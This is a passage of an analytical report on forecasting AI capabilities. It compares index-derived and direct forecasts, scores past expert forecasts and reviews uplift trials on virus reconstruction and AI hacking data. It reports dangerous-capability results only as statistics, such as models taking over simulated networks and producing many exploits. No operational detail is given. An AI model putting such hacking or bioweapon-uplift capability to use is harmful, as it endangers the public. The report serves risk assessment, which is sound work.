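The index predicted capabilities much better than the release date did, which supports using two steps instead of one. Using three factors improved the predictions a little more. This improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods, which predicted best, but it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. A standard test also found only one factor in the data. The extra structure seems large enough to improve a prediction slightly but too small to count as a separate ability.

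The typical error with the single average was nearly half the standard deviation between configurations. The test was also fairly easy, because the other eleven benchmarks always included three of the work-related ones, and all the models already existed. A forecaster converting a future index value into a hacking score should expect larger errors.

The conversion also works better for groups of models than for individual ones. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) measures how well models predict events in simulated worlds, a skill quite different from most of those in the ECI. Models' combined scores correlated with the ECI at 0.86 (confidence interval 0.69 to 0.93). But changing the instructions moved individual models by up to 13 places in the ranking. A similar relationship for a dangerous skill would help predict when leading models in general will have that skill, but it couldn't settle whether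 a particular model has it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recommends its index mainly for benchmarks on which few models have been tested. Where models' strengths differ a lot, the paper suggests that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may work better.

### Averaging the two forecasts

A forecaster who has both a derived and a direct forecast can combine them. The usual method is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error.

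Suppose the derived forecast for a hacking threshold is 15 months with a standard error of 6, and the direct forecast is 8 months with a standard error of 8. The precisions are 1/36 and 1/64, so the derived forecast gets 64% of the weight and the direct one 36%. The combined forecast is

0.64 × 15 + 0.36 × 8 = 12.5 months

The combined forecast's standard error is 4.8 months, smaller than that of either original forecast. But that figure is correct only if the two forecasts have independent errors, and they rarely do. The derived forecast uses a conversion curve fitted to the same hacking results that the direct forecast extends. Both forecasts will be too late if the token budget in those tests was too small, or if AI progress in general speeds up.

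The correlation between the errors determines how much the second forecast is worth.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the derived forecast | Combined forecast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 12.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 0.5 | 77% | 13.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 0.75 | 100% | 15 months | 6 months |

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the direct forecast barely reduces the uncertainty, and at 0.75 it doesn't reduce it at all. To estimate the correlation, a forecaster could backtest both methods on the same past capabilities and see whether their errors tend to be in the same direction. Few capabilities have a long enough record for this, so in practice the forecaster has to assume a value and check how much the combined forecast depends on it.

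Averaging dates also causes a problem if the errors follow a bell curve. A direct forecast of 8 months with a standard error of 8 months then implies a 16% chance that the capability has already arrived, which is impossible if tests have just shown that it hasn't. The forecaster can avoid this by combining forecasts of ability on a given date, and then working out when ability will cross the threshold.

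The forecaster should also check whether the two forecasts are compatible. A gap of 7 months is unremarkable, because two independent forecasts with these standard errors would typically differ by about 10 months. If both standard errors were 2 months, the same gap would suggest that at least one method rested on a false assumption. In that case, the forecaster would do better to look for the mistake than to average the forecasts, because neither method would support the average of 11.5 months.

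### Letting each field depart from the trend

A hierarchical model is a more careful way to combine the evidence. It estimates the general trend and each field's departure from it at the same time, so each test result enters the calculation only once. A simple version would be

ability in a field = general ability + head start + extra pace × time + the model's own deviation

The head start and the extra pace apply to the field as a whole, while the deviation applies to a single AI model, such as a release that is unusually good at hacking. The statistical model uses data from all the fields to estimate how large such departures usually are, and it reduces its estimate of a large departure when the evidence for it is weak.

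In the earlier example, a field was 9 points ahead of the general index. Suppose fields typically differ from the general trend by about 4 points. If the forecaster had measured the 9-point lead with a standard error of 6, the hierarchical model would reduce it to 2.8 points, and the forecast date would be about 13 months away. With a standard error of 2, the model would reduce the lead only to 7.2 points, and the date would be about 9 months away. As direct evidence accumulates, the forecast moves from the general trend towards the field's own trend.

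A hierarchical model would help with a case like Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. Given that result alone, it would attribute much of the lead to one unusual release. GPT-5.5, from a different developer, was also ahead, which makes it more likely that the whole field was moving faster. Epoch AI's current domain indices can't distinguish these explanations over the long run, because they all share the general index's overall pace.

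Public test results in biology are sparse, so the model would rely mostly on the general trend and give a wide range of dates. That range would still depend on the assumption that other fields show how far biology might depart from the trend, and a few indices in subjects such as mathematics, software and hacking are a poor guide to laboratory work. Zhu's results give some reason to let fields depart from a single index, but they suggest that the gain may be small for fields that already have good tests.

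### Predicting uplift from cheap tests

The same approach can extend one link further along the chain, from test scores to uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose running human trials only occasionally, would predict uplift with an ordinary regression:

predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in its benchmark. They would use different benchmarks for different dangers. For biology, they suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with a test of how reliably a model follows instructions, and for hacking, a general programming test with exercises in writing exploits.

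Suppose trials with three older models found uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the models had scored 20%, 40% and 60% on a biology test. The ratio rises by 0.2 for every 10 points, so a new model that scores 75% has a predicted ratio of 2.3. If the developer runs a new trial whenever the predicted ratio exceeds 2.2, this model needs one, but a model that scored 65% would not.

Real data are much less orderly. Vaccaro and colleagues list the public trials on harmful tasks, and only five of the nine entries include uplift ratios. In one of Anthropic's trials, people tried to reconstruct a virus with help from different models.

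| Model | Approximate ECI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 141 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 1.97 |

The first two ECI values are conversions from the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Between the first two models, uplift rose by 0.5 while general capability hardly changed. Between the second and third, general capability rose by 9 points and uplift by only 0.15. The general index would have been a poor predictor here. A biology benchmark might do better. However, the differences in uplift could also be noise, which is hard to judge because the number of participants isn't public.

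Trials of the same kind of task can also give different results. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported an uplift ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon. In a later trial of the same kind of task, the model's ratio was 1.5, and the difference from people without AI was not statistically significant. A regression fitted to a handful of results like these could match them closely and still predict the next one badly, especially if it includes several benchmarks.

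The data also cover a limited range. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should worry safety researchers, but the highest published ratio in their list is 2.5. A regression could be reasonably accurate between 1 and 2.5 and still fail to predict when a model will reach 5. For now, such predictions seem more useful for choosing which models to test in a trial than for replacing the trial.

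### When the conversion fails

A conversion curve describes the models that researchers used to fit it, so a new kind of training can make it obsolete. Ruan and colleagues found an early example when they compared models answering directly with models asked to reason step by step. Knowledge and programming scores were much more important for predicting mathematics results when the models reasoned step by step. The predictions were still accurate, but each way of using the models needed its own curve, and a forecaster can't fit a curve for a technique that nobody has invented. A curve could also fail if developers begin to train models intensively on hacking, since hacking scores could then rise while the general index barely moves.

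Forecasts from an index can be wrong when the threshold lies beyond the range of past data, even without a new technique. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the rule from there gives about 67 hours for GPT-6 Astra (ECI 169) and about 134 hours for Claude Fable 5.2 (ECI 174). But in November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

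METR had changed its tasks by then and may not have tested both models, so the mismatch isn't all conversion error. But a factor of 2.5 to 5 is about five to eight months of progress at the latest pace METR measured, as large as the disagreements forecasters hope to settle by combining methods.

Conversions also become unreliable near the top of a test's score range. In a comment on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos system card preview*, one analyst converted SWE-Bench Verified scores into time horizons. The rise from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview implied a jump from 6 hours to 34.4. The analyst had never published the method because nobody knew the highest achievable score, and without that figure "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

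The ECI formula has the same weakness. With a slope of 0.1 and a maximum of 100%, that rise corresponds to 13 index points. If faulty problems limit the maximum to 95%, it corresponds to 27 points, and the additional 14 points represent about a year of progress.

Tasks that require several skills at once are even harder to predict. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack like The Last Ones.

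| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A forecaster who tracked only the individual steps would see a modest improvement, from 90% to 99%, while full takeovers went from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. The true rise may be more gradual, because steps in a real attack aren't independent and a model can often retry failed ones. A curve fitted to complete attacks could capture the rise, but only after some models had started to succeed.

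The steps may also require different abilities. Suppose a task requires both exploiting a flaw and planning a long operation, each with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 170 in both succeeds about 7% of the time. A model with 180 in one and 160 in the other has the same average but succeeds only about 3.5% of the time. Using several numbers per model, as Ruan and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this problem, because their formula adds the abilities together and so lets great skill at programming make up for poor planning. In a real attack, a model that loses track of its plan may never use its programming skill.

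## Which forecasts have been more accurate?

Forecasters can find out how much these problems matter by checking old forecasts against what happened. The simplest score is the error in months. If a forecaster expects a capability in January 2028 and it arrives in April 2026, the forecast was 21 months too late. Forecasters can't calculate this error until the capability arrives.

Coverage measures whether forecasters were as uncertain as they should have been. Many forecasters give an interval that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. If only 7 out of 10 such intervals contain the result, coverage is 70%, so the intervals were too narrow. Very wide intervals get high coverage even if they are useless, so width matters too.

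The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 30% for something that happens scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Some questions are harder than others, so Brier scores give a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

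### Forecasts of general progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer forecasting questions about AI every month. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

One of the first questions, in mid-2025, asked for the best score that any AI model would achieve on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The record shown to the panel was 19%. Each expert gave a median and a range with a 50% chance of containing the result.

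| Date | Median expert | Typical 50% range | Median member of the public | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10 points too low, but the result was just inside the typical expert's range. The later forecasts were much less accurate. Models passed 75% by September 2026 at the latest, at least 51 months before the experts' date. The 94% figure comes from Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. That figure is plausible, given that OpenAI scored even higher on the harder Tier 4 problems.

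Todd, who was also on the panel, first forecast 32%, almost certainly for the end of 2025, which makes the miss about 9 points. Todd gives the date as the end of 2026, which would make the miss more than 60 points, but LEAP's question didn't include that date. Its first date was 1 January 2026.

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel also forecast the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

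Todd writes that by April models had reached the 3 hours most people expected, but Mythos Preview, which came out that month, beat only the public's median forecast. Later models, with 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, have probably passed the other two medians. For the experts' forecast to hold, the 80% horizon would have to be only about an eighth as long as the 50% horizon.

The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which was the pace before 2024. Since then, it has doubled about every four months. At that faster pace, it would reach about 6 hours by the end of the year, as Todd predicted.

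Neither of these measures is a capability index, although people often use both as signs of general progress. Few forecasts of an actual index are old enough to score. The longest forecast described earlier, made in late 2025, was almost exactly right after eight months but 8 ECI points too low after thirteen.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from April 2025 that describes a rapid path to superintelligence, forecast progress that was too fast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace by early 2026. For example, the scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

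The grade for that scenario depends on the method of calculation. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged over categories instead. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error.

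### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

The clearest forecasting error about a dangerous capability concerns virology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Among the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

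The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached each of 13 capabilities.

| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
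| The same, with safeguards against misuse of models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk is higher if a model does well on a troubleshooting test than if half of non-experts can actually make a virus, which is odd because the second seems much more alarming. The group was small, so the difference may be noise, but it may also mean that the experts hadn't thought carefully about how a test score relates to practical help.

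Most participants expected models to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had. The forecast was at least 57 months too late, counting only to January 2030. Models had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

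The risk estimates themselves are almost impossible to score. If there is no such epidemic in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both get near-perfect Brier scores (about 0.00001 and 0.0002), even though the second forecast is five times the first.

Forecasts of how much AI would help people with laboratory work were wrong in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had several AI models from summer 2025. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results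 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters collectively expected an uplift ratio of about 2.3. The measured ratio was about 0.8, which was not statistically different from 1. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so a modest benefit is still possible. But a true success rate of 27% would have produced about 21 successes in the AI group, so chance alone doesn't explain the overestimate.

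The same generation of models had therefore done much better than experts expected on a virology test but much worse than they expected at helping novices with practical work.

Expertise did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results most accurately and the virologists least accurately, but Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored older forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

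The *AI 2027* scenario also predicts dangerous capabilities. Its leading model of late 2025 is good at hacking and could give terrorists substantial help designing biological weapons. The AI Futures Project judged the biology prediction to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the risk levels they assigned to their models. It found that models were very good at helping people hack but was unsure how well they could hack on their own. Mythos Preview's takeover of The Last Ones in April 2026, a few months after the scenario's date, resolved much of that uncertainty. These predictions don't specify a precise test, so nobody can measure their error in months.

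### The same forecasters on both kinds of question

Comparing LEAP with the biorisk survey can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of who answered them. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, avoided this problem by asking the same 421 people about both benchmarks and risk levels at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior people in AI who expected fast progress.

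| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

Cybench, the only test of hacking, has the largest error and the lowest coverage. Percentage points can mislead near 0% and 100%, but the Cybench error is also the largest in log-odds, at 1.0 compared with about 0.6 for OSWorld. The coverage figures include only the minority of forecasters who chose to give intervals. The OSWorld coverage figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%.

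The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, partly because two groups of respondents made large errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on the benchmark. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that people who answered after the announcement generally expected faster progress. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

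The survey's risk questions were about OpenAI's safety framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Participants gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hacking rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Will chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
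| Will model autonomy rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Will persuasion rise from medium to high? | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of that comes from the miss on the biology question, without which the average would be 0.14. Three questions are far too few to tell whether this group was bad at forecasting risk.

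A model could meet OpenAI's definition of high risk either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving substantial help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters explained that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they gave too little weight to the second.

### Why were the forecasts wrong?

Many forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd admits to this, explaining that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so a forecast halfway between the old and new trends seemed reasonable. The faster trend continued. LEAP's forecast of METR's horizon seems to have the same fault, even though the faster pace had lasted two years by spring 2026. This error affects forecasts of an index as much as forecasts of a particular danger.

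The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, so an expectation of slow general progress can't explain why they underestimated Cybench scores. They misjudged how general progress would translate into hacking scores. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that participants left and found that some had not looked at the existing trend on Cybench. Others thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they were wrong about what companies would publish rather than about AI's capabilities.

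The laboratory trial is another case of poor conversion. Its forecasters were asked about existing models, so they didn't have to predict any AI progress. They misjudged how much those models would help a beginner who has to keep cells alive for weeks.

Some forecasts look wrong only because of the rules for deciding what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the event counts, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. But under LEAP's rules, a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, reports it, and that could take years. If the report comes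 in 2028, the same forecast scores 0.005.

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings have a similar problem, because the company's own decision settles the question. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the high rating as a precaution. A forecaster who gave that rating a 30% chance may have judged the models' abilities well but underestimated OpenAI's caution. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* also swaps the starting ratings for hacking and biology, listing hacking as medium and biology as low.

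Benchmarks have clearer but still imperfect rules. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured it at 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

Forecasters could separate the first two causes by recording their intermediate steps. Suppose someone predicts that the best model will have an index value of 165 and score 40% on a hacking test, using a curve with a slope of 0.1 to convert index values to scores. The best model actually reaches 170 and scores 70%. The forecaster's curve gives 52% at 170, so 12 points of the 30-point error came from underestimating general progress and 18 from a poor conversion. None of the surveys described here collected answers in this form, so anyone dividing up the forecasters' errors has to rely on indirect clues.

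### Were dangerous capabilities harder to forecast?

Putting the long-range forecasts next to the index forecast makes specific capabilities look much harder to predict.

| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index value in November 2026, from late 2025 | About 166 | 174 | More than half a year of progress |
| 75% on FrontierMath | End of 2030 | By September 2026 | At least 51 months |
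| AI matches the best virology team | After 2030 | April 2025 | At least 57 months |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | More than 27 years |

But the largest error is in mathematics, and the FrontierMath error is nearly as large as the virology error. These forecasts give little reason to think that dangerous capabilities are harder to predict than equally specific harmless ones.

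The index forecast also covered 13 months and extended a measured trend, while the others looked five years or more ahead and relied on people's judgment. People forecast single tests much more accurately over shorter periods, as with LEAP's forecast for the end of 2025 and most of AI Digest's benchmarks. A five-year forecast of an index might have been as inaccurate as the long-range judgments, but the ECI is too new for anyone to check this until about 2030.

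Any review of long-range date forecasts after a year or two will also be biased, finding mostly underestimates of progress. A forecast for 2030 is shown to be too late if the event happens in 2025, but no one can show that the forecast was too early until 2030 has passed. In the biorisk survey, models quickly reached two of the 13 capabilities, and those forecasts immediately counted as underestimates. If some of the other 11 take until 2040, their forecasts will count as overestimates only much later. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a score at the end of 2025, don't have this problem. LEAP's and AI Digest's errors on those were smaller and did not all go in the same direction.

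Errors on specific capabilities are also easier to notice. An index 8 points above its forecast means little to most people, but on a test with a slope of 0.2, the same 8 points raise the expected score from 20% to 55%. If the forecaster converted the index into a test score perfectly, both forecasts contain the same error, but a company that expected occasional successful attacks might see more than half succeed.

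There is some evidence that hacking was harder to forecast than other skills over the past two years. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey made their largest error on hacking, and progress twice outpaced the AI Security Institute's cyber trends. But the survey's hacking result comes from one benchmark, Cybench, and general progress also sped up over the same period. In biology, forecasts were too high or too low depending on whether they were about test scores or practical help.

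### What would a fair test look like?

No published study seems to have scored derived and direct forecasts of the same dangerous capabilities. The backtest in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* comes closest, but it used ordinary benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the paper's derived forecast missed by about as much as AI Digest's survey did. This comparison covers only one harmless benchmark, and the survey's participants had probably considered general AI progress as well as past scores on the benchmark.

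A proper comparison would require both methods to predict the same exact quantity, such as the share of 20 attempts in which the best available model takes over a particular simulated network. Comparing a forecast of ECI with a direct forecast of hacking would have the same problem as the existing record, because the two forecasts predict different things.

Both methods would also need to use only data from before the same cut-off date. This is difficult with an index because later results can change older models' scores, so the researchers would have to use an archived copy. They would also have to remove the target test from the index if it was one of the inputs. The direct forecaster could still use earlier results on the target test, and the derived forecaster could use them to fit the conversion curve.

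People who design a forecasting method today know that reasoning models succeeded and that progress sped up, even if they use only old data. Similarly, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that many studies testing AI models as forecasters on past events acknowledge that information about the answers leaked in. The safest solution is to publish forecasts before the results exist, although this means waiting a year or more to check them.

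The test conditions also have to be fixed in advance: the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, the version of the task, and whether the model runs without its safeguards. Someone has to commit to testing every leading model, or the result will depend on which scores developers choose to release. Under LEAP's rules for FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI is the source, Tier 4 is excluded, and the organisers will try to have models tested on the original set if the problems change.

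Finally, both methods should give probabilities for fixed dates, which avoids the bias towards forecasts that fail early. Suppose the derived method gives a 30% chance that a model will succeed in at least half of its attempts within a year, and the direct method gives 60%. Their Brier scores will be 0.49 and 0.16 if a model does, and 0.09 and 0.36 if none does. The comparison should also include a simple rule, such as assuming that the score won't change, because both methods might do worse than that.

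One such result is very weak evidence about which method is better. If the methods' Brier scores differ by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies between targets with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes 64 independent targets for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. No field of dangerous capability has that many tests with a usable record. Even 64 targets from 2026 wouldn't be independent, because a single speed-up in AI progress would affect them all. Researchers would need several cut-off dates, some before a change of pace and some after. They could start with programming and mathematics, which have long records, and then see whether the same method is also more accurate in hacking. In biology they would first need tests where models don't already outscore the experts.

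## What does each forecast tell us about real harm?

Even an exactly correct forecast may be of little use for predicting harm. If the ECI keeps rising at 14 points a year, the best model will score about 188 in late 2027, but that score doesn't measure attacks, victims or costs. A forecast that a model will take over a particular test network does describe an attack, but an attack on a test network has no victims.

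### What an index point means

A one-point increase in ECI does not correspond to a fixed increase in expected benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, three models had the following results on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a mathematics competition for strong school students, and on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which are much harder.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
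|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 141 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 87% | 25% |

The first 11 points added 62 percentage points on the easier test and 6 on the harder one. The next 9 points added 18 on each.

Models with the same ECI can also get very different scores on a single test. In the same data, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a run of Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both had an ECI of 138.6, but they scored 73% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME. The index includes that test, so scores could differ even more on a hacking test outside the index.

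Epoch AI's old rule that METR's time horizon doubles with every 5-point rise in the ECI nearly holds under one check but not under another. On current trends, time horizons double every 3.6 months, and the ECI rises by about 4.2 points in that time. But the levels reached since Claude Opus 4.5 imply nearly 10 points per doubling, though METR's change of tasks makes that figure less reliable. A 20-point rise in the ECI would make time horizons 27 times as long at the first rate and 4 times as long at the second.

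Steady growth in an index can also hide a sudden change in what attackers could do. Wiblin makes this point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* about Mythos Preview, whose results some critics saw as continuing a straight line. In one comparison he cites, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2 fully working exploits for a version of Firefox and Mythos Preview produced 181. If Mythos Preview matched Claude Fable 5 in general ability, it was about 7.5 ECI points ahead of Opus 4.6. On a test with a slope of 0.2, that lead multiplies the odds of success by 4.5. If the two models made equally many attempts, a 90-fold rise would require a slope of at least 0.6, about three times as steep as ARC-AGI's. It seems more likely that Mythos Preview was unusually good at this task, but in either case forecasters would have had no warning of such a jump from the index alone.

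The top index value also leaves out price. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026. The median takeover of Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If the same rate applied to hacking, an equally good attack would cost about $13 a year later. Many more people could then afford it, even if the best model had not improved.

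### From virology questions to laboratory work

A score on a test of dangerous capabilities should be easier to interpret, because the test resembles the danger. o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a beginner with o3 might seem to have something like an expert at hand. Active Site's randomised trial tested that inference in a laboratory, with o3 among the available models.

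For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

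Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that AI gave no help.

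The secondary results look somewhat better for AI.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grew human cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that would mean about two more successes for every hundred people who try.

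Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between this modest effect and the models' test scores. One is that the tests leave out what beginners find hard. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA assembly task, models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group requested its first materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells or good technique look like.

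The other explanation is that the participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though models had by then outperformed experts at troubleshooting from images. If this explains much of the gap, uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, with no change in any index or benchmark. But the people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

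The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be. Participants worked on separate tasks and didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or carry one project from start to finish. A real attacker would have to do all three, and the trial can't show how much AI would help with them.

No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with newer models. The strongest model in the Active Site trial was probably GPT-5, which participants could use only for about the last two weeks. The top ECI value has since risen by 24 points. We don't know how much that has raised a novice's chances, and biology tests on which models already outscore the experts won't show it.

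### More flaws found, but how many more victims?

Hacking test results have a clearer real-world counterpart. Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity software flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the total number of disclosed flaws by mid-year was running more than 46% above the forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST's forecasters attribute the rise to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in how organisations report flaws.

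In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September 2026, after the launch of Claude Fable 5. The share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between the two polls.

| What the data count | Result |
|---|---|
| Severe flaws disclosed by 21 organisations | About 5 times the earlier record by July 2026 |
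| US adults who experienced a cyber incident | No detectable rise from June to September 2026 |
| Published reports of AI-assisted attacks | 80 in 2025, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November |

The last row comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database. The share of its cases in which AI did some of the attack work itself, instead of just assisting a person, also rose, from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. But by its own account, the database counts only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. Security firms that are looking harder for signs of AI will find more, and only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

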